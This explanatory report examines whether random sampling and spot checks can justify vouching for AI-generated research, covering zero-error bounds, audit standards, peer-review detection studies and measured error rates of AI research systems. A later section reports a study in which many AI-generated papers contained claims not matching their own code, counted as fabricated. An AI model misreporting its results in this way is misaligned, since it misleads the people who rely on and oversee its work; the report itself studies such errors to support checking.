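# Whether spot-checking and sampling assurance work for AI-generated research

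## What does a clean spot check allow someone to claim?

Sampling assurance is confidence in a whole body of work based on close checks of part of it. An accountant auditing a company's books examines some of the invoices and gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole. A customs office assays samples from a shipload of ore and charges duty on the entire cargo. People use sampling when there are too few inspectors to check everything, and that shortage has become acute for AI-generated research. This report uses that term for papers, proofs, analyses or code whose main intellectual steps an AI system produced, regardless of who edited or released them. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on a single day in October 2026, as Mint reported in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

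Someone, such as an author, a journal, or a company that wants to build on a result, still has to vouch for AI-generated research. This signer is responsible for every item they vouch for, including those nobody has read. Suppose the signer carefully reads forty papers from a large collection and finds nothing wrong. The claims they can then make about the other papers depend partly on how the forty were chosen and partly on whether the signer would have noticed a fault.

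### Spot checks and random samples

Most spot checks are informal. A reader opens the papers that look important, the ones in a familiar field, or the first ten in the folder. Auditors call the last of these block selection. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit sampling, describes it as rarely appropriate for drawing conclusions about a whole population, because neighbouring items tend to be more like each other than like the rest.

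When a checker chooses papers informally, nobody can work out what chance a faulty paper had of being picked. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, judged an estimate of error frequency from such a sample to be worth "no more than the reputation of the man that signs the report". The check should justify the signature, but on Deming's view readers can trust such an estimate only as far as they already trust the signer.

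A random sample removes that doubt if the signer settles a few things before anyone starts reading. One is the batch, the fixed, finite set of results from which the sample is drawn. The list of these results has to be complete, because sampling from a list can't reveal a fault in something missing from it.

It matters as much whether the fault rate refers to claims or to papers. Suppose each paper makes 20 claims, and each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. Then about 18% of the papers (1 − 0.99²⁰) contain at least one wrong claim, so "under 5% faulty" could be true of the claims but false of the papers. The signer also has to define a fault. In an example from IAASA, a clerk posts a payment to the wrong customer's account. The total that customers owe stays the same, so an auditor who is testing that total may not count the mistake. A mathematician would similarly have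 to decide whether to count a wrong page number in a citation, or a lemma that is false as stated but easy to repair.

A tolerable error rate and a confidence level complete the plan. The tolerable error rate is the highest share of faulty items the signer will accept. The confidence level sets how unlikely a clean sample would have to be if the true error rate were that high.

Auditors also have rules for sampled items that they cannot check or that contain errors, and research would need similar rules. An auditor who cannot carry out the planned check on a selected item, or a suitable alternative, must count that item as faulty. Under this rule, a proof that the checker cannot follow counts as a failure, and the checker may not replace it with an easier one. An auditor also may not dismiss an error as a one-off. IAASA allows that only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work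 has shown with a high degree of certainty that the error does not represent the rest. A signer who repairs the one bad paper in a sample should not then report the sample as clean, because the repair gives no reassurance about the other papers.

### The zero-error bound

Let p be the share of faulty items in a large batch. One random draw avoids the faulty items with probability 1 − p, and n draws all avoid them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is small and the sample nevertheless comes back clean, an error rate as high as p becomes hard to believe. Convention puts "small" at 5%. Setting

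(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is the zero-error bound, the highest error rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sample in which the checker found no error. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the same expression for small clinical trials in which no patient had suffered a given side effect. They left the 5% open, so that a researcher can put in any other level.

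Taking logarithms gives a shortcut called the rule of three. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so np is roughly 3 and p is roughly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were claiming operations without complications to use the rule, and recommended it for samples above 30. The shortcut errs on the cautious side, giving a bound of 10% at n = 30, where the exact bound is 9.5%, and 30% at n = 10, where the exact bound is 26%. If the signer's forty clean papers had been picked at random, the signer could claim an error rate under about 7.3%.

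A signer who knows what they want to claim can find the required sample size by solving the formula for n, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up to the next whole number. For a tolerable rate p of 5%, the result is 58.4, so the signer needs 59 items. A rate of 1% requires 299 items, and 0.1% requires 2,995. The rest of the table uses the same formula with other confidence levels.

| Claim about the batch | Clean items needed, 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
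|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% faulty | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| Under 5% faulty | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| Under 1% faulty | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| Under 0.1% faulty | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more reading, but claiming an error rate ten times lower takes about ten times as much. A checker who needs one working day per paper would spend twelve weeks on 59 papers and about twelve years on 2,995.

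Small samples have legitimate uses when the tolerable rate is high. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that, at a certain dose, permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive the drug along with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the results support little beyond the conclusion, at 90% confidence, that the rate of hearing loss under this combination is below 31%.

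All these figures apply only if the sample is clean. A single fault among 59 items raises the upper limit from just under 5% to 7.8%. To allow for one fault and still claim "under 5%", a signer should have planned on 93 items. Requiring a clean sample can also lead a signer to reject good work. If only 1% of a batch is faulty, a sample of 59 will still contain at least one fault about 45% of the time.

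"95% confidence" means that if 5% or more of the batch were faulty, a clean sample of 59 would turn up less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the batch has a 95% chance of being under 5% faulty, because that chance also depends on the fault rates of batches in general. Suppose nine batches in ten are 5% faulty and the tenth is flawless. Every flawless batch yields a clean sample, and so do nearly 5% of the faulty ones. Because faulty batches are nine times as common, about 30% of clean samples come from them.

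For this reason, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argued that an analyst should state what is already known about the likely rate and combine it with the sample. They also warned that a 95% bound, which people choose out of caution, can have the opposite effect in later calculations. The bound is an upper limit on the rate, and a laboratory that treats it as an estimate may prefer a system with known faults to one that has merely had less testing.

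### Why the size of the batch hardly matters

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ does not include the size of the batch. It works well for large batches, where each draw has probability p of finding a faulty item. It is slightly off for small ones, because removing each clean paper raises the share of faulty papers among the rest and makes the next draw a little more likely to find one. By the exact calculation, claiming "under 5% faulty" at 95% confidence requires 59 clean papers from a batch of 10,000, 57 from a batch of 1,000 and 45 from a batch of 100. The required sample is much smaller only for the batch of 100, where it is still nearly half the batch. IAASA likewise lists the effect of population size on sample size as negligible for large populations, and adds that sampling may be a poor alternative to other methods for small ones.

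Rules like "check one in ten" therefore give very uneven protection. A clean check of 10 papers from a batch of 100 is compatible with as many as 24 faulty papers in the batch, or 24%. A clean check of 1,000 papers from a batch of 10,000 is compatible with at most 28, or 0.28%. The possible error rate is more than 80 times higher in the smaller batch, even though both checks cover the same fraction of papers.

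A clean spot check puts an upper bound on the rate of faulty papers, but the person who signs off is responsible for the number of them. A rate under 5% allows up to four faulty papers in a batch of 100 and up to 499 in a batch of 10,000. Batch size also strongly affects how many papers the signer must read when the tolerable rate is so low that it allows no faulty papers. For example, claiming a rate under 0.1% for a batch of 1,000 means claiming that none are faulty, and the signer must read 950 of them to have 95% confidence in that claim.

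### What auditors mean by sampling risk

Auditors have long signed off on work they only partly checked. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets out its sampling rules in *AS 2315*. The standard includes an example that matches the calculation above. If the tolerable deviation rate is 5% and a sample of 60 contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If the sample contains two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is unacceptably high.

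The 5% in this example applies to tests of controls, in which the auditor checks whether staff followed a procedure, such as getting a manager's approval before making a payment. A payment made without approval may still be correct, and PCAOB expects wrong figures to be rarer than breaches of procedure. But a paper whose proof fails has not established its result, so a signer who uses the auditor's 5% for a batch of proofs accepts a good deal more error than the auditor does.

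Sampling risk is the chance that a properly drawn sample misrepresents the batch. An auditor may accept a bad set of accounts because the sample happened to miss the errors, or reject a good set because the sample happened to include the few errors there were. A false rejection wastes effort, but further work usually exposes it. Auditors worry mainly about false acceptance, because afterwards nobody has a reason to look again. The PCAOB says auditors who quantify this risk might allow 5% to 10% in a test of controls.

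An auditor may sometimes accept a much higher risk that the sample misses a material error, because other checks also reduce the overall risk. PCAOB's model multiplies four risks: that the error arises, that the company's own controls miss it, that the auditor's analysis of the overall figures misses it, and that the detailed sample misses it. Suppose an auditor wants a total risk of 5%, assumes the error will arise, expects the controls to miss it half the time and expects the analysis to miss 30% of what gets through. The sample may then have a 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, chance of missing the error. By the zero-error formula, 22 clean items would meet that standard against a tolerable rate of 5%, compared with 59 if the auditor relied on the sample alone. PCAOB cautions that risk levels from sampling in other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit combines many related tests. For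 the same reason, a signer with no independent controls behind the papers can't justify using the auditor's smaller sample.

The other evidence also helps explain why the PCAOB lets auditors select items by judgment, since the auditor's opinion never depends on the selected items alone. Deming would not have accepted selection by judgment as a basis for an estimate.

Larger samples reduce sampling risk but not nonsampling risk, which is the risk that the auditor examines a faulty item and misses the fault. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, in the wording that applies until 15 December 2026, describes two ways this can happen. The auditor may choose a procedure that cannot expose the error. For example, writing to the customers listed in the books will not reveal customers the books leave out. Or the auditor may use a sound procedure but not recognise the error. Either failure would persist even if the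 auditor examined every item.

PCAOB holds that planning, supervision and proper conduct within the audit firm can reduce this risk to a negligible level, and its model of audit risk assumes that they have. That assumption is at least defensible for invoices and bank statements. Medical reviewers are more cautious. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ accounts for the number of patients but assumes that the researchers looked thoroughly.

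### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance and word their conclusions differently for each. A full audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and the auditor states positively that the accounts give a fair picture. Limited assurance, the usual level for a review of half-yearly figures, rests mostly on questioning management and comparing figures. The accountant words this conclusion negatively, stating that nothing came to light to suggest the accounts are wrong.

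Neither grade corresponds to a fixed percentage. The PCAOB justifies the uncertainty left in a full audit by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm a wrong opinion would do. If that comparison does not favour sampling, the auditor must examine all the data.

An informal spot check of AI-generated papers supports at most a negative statement, such as "We read some of these papers and noticed no errors." This is weaker than the conclusion of a limited review, which at least follows a plan, and it commits the signer to almost nothing. A random sample can support a firmer claim: "We drew 59 of these 10,000 papers at random, checked each in full and found no fault. If 5% or more were faulty, and we recognise faults when we see them, we would get a result like this less than one time in twenty." A reader can act on that claim and can see that it depends on the checkers' ability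 to recognise faults.

### The batch and the process behind it

The statement is about 10,000 existing papers, but many people who rely on a check want to know whether they can trust what the same AI system writes next month. Answering that requires a claim about the process that produces the papers.

Deming considered this distinction vital and complained that most statistics books missed it. He called a study enumerative when it serves a decision about the material in hand, such as what to pay for a shipload of ore, and analytic when it serves a decision about the process that made the material. He told them apart by imagining that every item in the batch had been examined. That would fully answer an enumerative question, within the limits of the examination method, but would leave an analytic question open. For example, a signer who read all of last month's papers would know how many of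 them were wrong but would still be guessing about the next ones.

The 95% applies only to the first kind of question, the enumerative problem. Deming argued that in such a problem a statistician can reduce the sampling error to any level the client will pay for, but that in an analytic problem nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision, because nobody has data on future conditions. He quoted an airline's letter promising that nine of its aircraft would have flown 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and asked how past tests could cover every future condition.

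Extending a sample's result to later work requires knowledge of the subject, and sometimes that knowledge is enough. Deming had worked with a railway that hauled iron ore pellets, where two years of tests showed little connection between the length of a train and the average load per car. The engineers and accountants used the finding for later years because they knew enough about the loading to be confident that it would persist. They could not have established this from statistical theory. A signer who extends last month's clean sample to next month's papers is likewise judging that the AI model, its instructions, the problems people give it and the way they select its output will all stay much the same.

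Samples chosen by judgment have some value for finding where a process fails, though they are poor for estimating a batch's error rate. Deliberately checking work done under very different conditions may reveal more about where failures occur than a random sample of mostly ordinary cases.

The two settings also differ in where independence comes from. Carter and Woolson assume independent patients because they want to learn about future patients. For a fixed batch, the random draw replaces that assumption. If fifty papers in a thousand are faulty, a random sample of 57 has the same small chance of missing them all, whether the faults came from fifty separate slips or one shared misconception. A claim about a process requires the results themselves to be independent.

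### Three conditions

A clean sample therefore supports the claims people want to make from it only under three conditions. First, the error rate must be stable and possible to estimate. Stability matters only for claims about a process, because the error rate of a finished batch is fixed. Second, the errors must be of kinds that reviewers know, because a checking procedure covers only the faults its designers had in mind. For example, an auditor cannot find unlisted customers by writing to listed ones. Third, the checker must be able to recognise an error on the page. The probability of doing so is the detection rate, and the sample sizes of 59, 299 and 2,995 were all calculated using a rate of 100%.

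## How well does checking a sample work on research done by people?

Peer review is the most careful check that most research papers get. A journal sends a manuscript to a few experts, who advise the editor whether to publish it. If these reviewers reliably recognised faults, a journal could have a random sample of its papers reviewed again and draw sound conclusions about the rest. Medical editors have tested reviewers by error seeding, which means planting known errors in a manuscript and counting how many they find.

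### What reviewers catch

Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Smith (1997), the editor of the *BMJ*, reported in *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none.

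The experiment tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither condition made a significant difference. Reviewers who signed noted an average of 1.7 weaknesses when the authors' names were hidden and 1.8 when they were shown. For reviewers who did not sign, the averages were 2.1 and 1.9.

A larger trial at the same journal produced similar numbers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*) sent reviewers three papers, each describing a randomised trial and containing nine major errors and five minor ones. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a self-teaching package and a third received nothing. The 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (Schroter,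 Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*).

Training helped reviewers slightly, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. On the second paper, the trained groups found about three major errors and the untrained group found 2.13. Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. A study in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) compared 286 pairs of reviews and found that neither a reviewer's academic position nor the number of papers they refereed a year had a detectable effect on review quality.

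Taken at face value, these counts put the chance of noticing any one major error between a quarter and a third, but they probably understate what reviewers can do. Letters by Greenhalgh and Wells in *Times Higher Education* describe how Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors without knowing that it was a test. She told the editors that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. Schroter's team also accepted that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper.

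A signer might therefore care more about whether reviewers recognised the paper as bad. Schroter's second paper contained nine major errors, and 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting it. Even this is an easy test, because the reviewer has nine chances to notice a problem. A reviewer with a 25% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, will notice at least one of eight errors about 90% of the time, but will notice the problem only 25% of the time in a paper that fails because of one bad step.

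The reviewers also caught some errors more often than others. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper named this flaw, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject. They more often missed errors about the study's context. All this evidence comes from medical trials, and Schroter and colleagues warned that it may not extend to other kinds of study.

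### Error rates in published papers

Errors that reviewers miss stay in the literature, and AI models have made it much cheaper to look for them. In October 2026 MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, published a search for errors in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before journal review. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich who co-wrote the study, described it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team asked an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to extract each paper's main theorems and look for explicit counterexamples, cases in which the theorem as written is false. The team then sorted the papers by the severity of the errors it found.

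| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intention is clear but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The fault rate can vary more than tenfold depending on what counts as a fault. In the earlier group, 64% of the papers had a main theorem that was false in some respect as written, but only about 6% had a major error. Even the lower figure is above the 5% that auditors use as an example of a tolerable rate. If 6% of the papers in a large batch had major errors and the checker recognised every one, there would be only about a 3% chance of finding none in a random sample of 59.

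The true rate could be higher than 6%, because a search for counterexamples would miss true theorems whose published proofs are broken, and the model may also have missed counterexamples that exist. The rate could also be lower if some of the counterexamples are wrong. Gehrunger says the study verified each one but does not say whether people did the verifying, so the 6% is best treated as the model's own count.

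The fall to 1.5% rests on two papers out of 137. The earlier rate would have produced about eight, and chance alone would give two or fewer only about 1% of the time, so something had probably changed. Gehrunger favors the explanation that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also allows that some of the newer papers are partly AI-generated and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. More than a quarter of arXiv papers from those two months acknowledged AI use. The explanations have opposite implications for a signer, because the first means the papers improved and the second means their errors became harder to find. In either case, a signer who relied in September on a rate measured in July would have been using an out-of-date figure.

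Older papers give a baseline closer to purely human work. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on the AI model GPT-5 over 2,500 randomly sampled papers from two leading AI conferences and one journal, the oldest from 2018. All had passed peer review. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs and tables that contradict the text. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The 2018 papers, which people wrote well before AI systems could do research, averaged 4.1 flagged mistakes.

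Most of the flagged mistakes were minor. Between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on where they appeared, had at least one mistake that the checker marked as potentially substantive, meaning that it might change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. Some mistakes were serious, such as a single error in probability theory that invalidated three of the four main theoretical results in a paper on optimal control.

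The study's team picked 60 papers at random from those with a potentially substantive flag and divided them among themselves to review. They judged 263 of the 316 flags in these papers, or 83.2%, to be real mistakes. The team and the checker agreed less about severity. Among the confirmed mistakes, the team called 86 substantive and the checker 76, but they agreed on only 62 of these. Since all 60 papers had a potentially substantive flag, the 83.2% may not hold for other papers, and the share of papers with a substantive mistake is still a model's estimate.

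To find out what the checker missed, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them. If that detection rate and the 83.2% precision applied to the whole collection, the average paper would contain about 6.5 objective mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6). This estimate is rough, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Still, a count of reported errors needs correcting for both false alarms and missed errors before it can be used as an error rate.

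In a smaller exercise, reported in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of mathematics. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and he confirmed the mistakes in all five himself. He chose the papers out of interest, so the results cannot be used to estimate an error rate for mathematics. He also noted that he did not know how many mistakes the AI had missed in the other papers.

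FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote to test AI models, comes closest to the sampling scheme in the previous section. In 2024 its authors estimated the error rate from a second review of a subsample. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the set, issued a correction addressing errors in 42% of the problems.

Until someone compares the definitions of error used in the subsample review and the later clean-up, we can't tell from the 42% figure whether the sampling failed. An error in a problem set can mean a wrong answer, a missing condition or wording that allows two readings. A review that counted only wrong answers could correctly report a low rate even if a later clean-up changed nearly half the problems. If the definitions did match, bad luck in the draw would be a poor explanation for a low estimate. With 42% of the problems faulty,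 a random subsample of only ten would contain no faulty problems less than one time in 200. The second reviewers would have to have looked at faulty problems and passed them.

### Random audits of laboratories

Formal random checks are rare in research, although Science Foundation Ireland, a public funder, has introduced random audits of laboratory scientists. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) used a simulation to estimate how many audits it would take to improve the literature.

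Their model has 100 competing laboratories, each with an effort level *e* between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer studies but fewer mistakes. The chance that a lab declares a false hypothesis true is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

where W, the chance of confirming a true hypothesis, is 0.8. Every lab starts with an effort of 75, which gives an α of 5%. At the minimum effort of 1, α is 67%. Labs earn credit for every positive finding, true or false, and the labs with the most credit are more likely to produce "child" labs that inherit their effort level. Careless labs publish more and therefore multiply. Without audits, only 0.2% of the simulations avoided a slide to the 67% maximum.

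Barnett and colleagues then added audits to their simulations. At regular intervals, auditors examine one randomly chosen lab that has published at least 50 papers, and close it if its false positive rate is in the worst third. The audited lab, the lab it came from and the labs it produced all raise their effort by five points. Auditing 1.35% of papers prevented the slide in 71% of simulations, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%.

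They estimate that the higher rate would cost $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. This seems inconsistent with their assumption that one auditor can check ten papers a month. At the auditor salary they use, $105,000 a year, that would cost about $17 per published paper, and $169 is roughly the cost if each audited paper takes a month. Either amount is small compared with the cost of a biomedical study.

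Unlike the random samples in the previous section, the audited papers in the model aren't used to estimate the error rate of the others. Auditing under 2% of papers helped mainly because related labs made more effort after an audit. The simulation assumes that extra effort instead of deriving it from evidence about how researchers behave. Barnett and colleagues said that only a trial could show whether audits would work in practice.

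In the main model the auditors also know each lab's true false positive rate, which no peer reviewer does. Adding a random error of up to about 20% in either direction did not make the audits less effective. But reviewers in the planted-error experiments mostly erred in one direction, by missing errors. In a version of the simulation closer to this, only a quarter of the papers with false findings contained a mistake that auditors could see, and audits still reduced false findings from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers.

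Auditors who only have to rank labs can miss three faults in four and still pick out the worst labs, as long as they miss faults at the same rate in every lab. But they could not tell someone signing off on the research how many faulty papers remain. For human research, then, a small random check that misses most faults might be a reasonable deterrent, provided that researchers respond to it, but a poor basis for vouching for the papers nobody read.

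### Why people trust work that nobody checked

Most researchers who cite a paper have neither checked it nor sampled the author's work. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing*, a feasibility study of audits in biomedical laboratories, notes that research still rests largely on trust among scientists. It adds that large drug companies had reported a very high failure rate when they tried to reproduce pivotal results from academic laboratories, mostly from papers in top journals. This trust is therefore sometimes misplaced, though it has grounds other than sampling.

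One reason to trust unchecked papers is the author's track record. If other people have used someone's results for years without trouble, that is some evidence about how the person works. Shared training is another reason, because authors and reviewers in a field learn the same methods and hear about the same typical mistakes. Reputation and sanctions also give authors a reason to take care with papers that nobody will check. This may be the weakest support, since Barnett's model starts from the observation that researchers are rewarded for the number of papers they publish, and Castillo-Ramirez says that journals rarely publish corrections in mathematics. Errors that stay out of the public record have few consequences for the author.

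Readers can also question a human author, who often knows where the argument is weak. One of the papers Castillo-Ramirez checked was his own, from 2023. He had wondered for some time whether a calculation in its last section was entirely correct, and his co-author had pointed out the mistake months before the AI flagged it. Anyone who asked either of them could have learned of the problem, although nothing in the published paper indicated it.

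If a signer draws a random sample from a finished batch and recognises every fault in it, the sample supports the same claim about the batch whoever wrote the papers. In practice, though, checks on human work also depend on the author being a person. Checkers can recognise faults partly because they share the author's training, and when they cannot follow a step, they can ask the author about it before counting the paper as a failure. Extending the result to next year's papers relies on the author's track record and assumes that the same person will go on working in the same way. It also relies on reputation and sanctions to keep the author careful.

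Prior beliefs about the researcher matter most when the sample is small. Suppose a hiring committee picks three papers at random from a candidate's long publication list, reads them closely and finds no errors. By the zero-error bound, the committee can rule out only error rates above about 63%, at 95% confidence. Nearly all its trust in the other papers comes from what it already believed about the candidate.

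## Do AI research systems have an error rate that can be measured and relied on?

Graders can measure an error rate for a finished batch of AI-generated research if they agree on what counts as an error. The rate may not hold for the next batch, because the AI model, its instructions and the questions people ask it can all change within weeks. Published rates range from 0.4% of the claims in one set of papers to 93.5% of the answers in a set of attempted proofs. Some of that spread comes from differences in the systems and their tasks, and some from differences in what the graders counted as an error.

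### Different kinds of claim

The company Edison Scientific built Kosmos, an AI system that analyses scientific data. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing data and searching the literature before writing its reports. To measure the reports' accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The scientists marked a statement "supported" if they could reproduce it or find support for it in the literature, and "refuted" if they reached a different result.

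The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements to be supported. The study also gives a percentage for each kind of statement, and only one set of counts matches all of these percentages.

| Kind of statement | Checked | Refuted | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 8 | 14.5% | 8% to 26% |
| Literature | 28 | 5 | 17.9% | 8% to 36% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 8 | 42.1% | 23% to 64% |
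| All | 102 | 21 | 20.6% | 14% to 29% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions that assumes a random sample. But Mitchener and colleagues picked three reports they considered representative, so the real uncertainty is larger. The grading could also have erred in either direction. Two competent analysts can get different results from the same data, so some "refuted" statements may be defensible. But when a grader was unsure because a statement was badly formed, the team clarified it and asked again, so some statements that an ordinary reader would have found wrong or meaningless may have been graded as correct.

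Synthesis statements, which interpret the results, failed more than twice as often as the others. Eight of the 21 errors were among the 19 synthesis statements. If the kind of statement made no difference, there would be that many or more less than 2% of the time. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and they report that independent evaluators found its claims too strong.

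The average error rate of 20.6% therefore depends on the mix of claims. Synthesis made up about a fifth of the statements in this sample. If it had made up half, with the other two kinds in the same proportion to each other, the average would have been 29% with no change in Kosmos itself. With no synthesis, it would have been 16%. A reader who skips to the conclusions will mostly be reading synthesis, so the best estimate of the error rate for that reader is 42%. A signer can avoid this problem by sampling each kind of claim separately.

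The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per story. A Kosmos report contains three or four discovery stories, each with about 25 claims. At the average rate, about five of the 25 would be wrong. If errors were independent, only about one story in 300 would have no wrong claims.

### What graders count as an error

In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, an AI research agent, the 700 problems then marked "open" in Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. Aletheia's verifier, an AI step that checks its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, passed 212 answers. Mathematicians then graded these answers, reaching a definite verdict on 200 and marking the other 12 as ambiguous (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

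Of the 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős intended. The other 50 were valid proofs of something else, often trivial, because the listed problem had a flaw or Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term. The error rate is therefore 68.5% if only flawed proofs count as errors, and 93.5% if valid proofs of the wrong statement count too.

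The mathematicians reviewed every answer that passed the verifier, so neither rate has sampling error for this batch. If the 200 answers are treated as a sample of how the same system would perform on similar problems, the interval is 62% to 75% for the first rate and 89% to 96% for the second. Neither rate covers the 488 problems for which no answer passed, so the study does not show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

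Experts did not always agree on a verdict. Five mathematicians graded one proof in which the model justified an important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted the step, one thought it too loose, and discussion did not settle the disagreement. The published paper uses an answer from another run for that problem. Most of the first-round graders were also working outside their specialties, because the team wanted to narrow the pool quickly and accepted that this might make the judgments noisier.

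After the grading, the number of solutions that seemed new fell from nine to four as people found older proofs in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an overview of AI in formal mathematics, gives the number as five. Feng and colleagues say all these decreases concerned novelty, not correctness, so the 68.5% did not change. But a signer who vouches that a result is new is relying on the less stable count.

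The definition matters just as much in experimental work. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues examined 144 AI-generated papers that came with code. They used a coding agent, an AI system that can read and run programs, to extract 6,978 claims, mostly numerical results, and compare each with the code. They called a claim fabricated if the data, method or result reported in the paper did not match what the code used, did or produced. This definition covers mismatches caused by bugs and wrong formulas as well as deceit.

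The agent verified 50.0% of the claims and judged 21.2% fabricated. It could not settle the remaining 28.8%, because the code was missing or insufficient. The auditors' rule counts an item nobody can check as faulty, which would make the error rate 50.0%.

The 21.2% is also likely to be too low, because the agent probably missed fabrications. Six AI researchers confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications it had flagged in 30 of the papers, but they did not search for others because that would have taken too much labour. Chen and colleagues also tried a second agent on the same 30 papers. It raised 337 flags, of which the researchers confirmed 270. If both agents divided the papers into the same claims, the first agent found no more than 53% of the fabrications (142 of at least 270). Chen and colleagues chose the first agent for the full study because it made fewer false accusations. A signer would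 have reason to prefer the second, because a missed fault leads to false acceptance.

The papers came from three automated research systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as their main authors. The intervals in the table treat each group as a random sample of papers from its source.

| Source | Papers | Claims fabricated | Claims not settled | Papers with at least one fabrication | 95% interval |
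|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43% | 27% to 61% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59% | 41% to 75% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81% | 63% to 92% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10% | 3% to 26% |

None of these sources has an error rate close to the pooled figure of 21.2%. That figure depends on how many claims each source contributed, so a different selection of papers would have given a different one. The agent found a fairly low share of all claims in the accepted conference papers to be fabricated, but it could settle fewer than a third of them, and 37% of those were fabricated.

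### How a measured rate expires

Deming's railway engineers had good reason to expect loading to stay the same, but someone who measures an AI research system's error rate seldom has good reason to expect that rate to hold steady.

The most obvious change is a new model. In Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 the leading model changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*. One checker would need twelve weeks to read a sample of 59 papers, which is longer than that median stay.

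A laboratory doesn't have to switch whenever another company takes the lead, so the seven weeks reflect the pace of the field more than how long any one error rate stays valid. But one supplier's models also change often. Epoch AI's table, which runs to June 2026, lists GPT-5 in August 2025, followed by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the last in April 2026.

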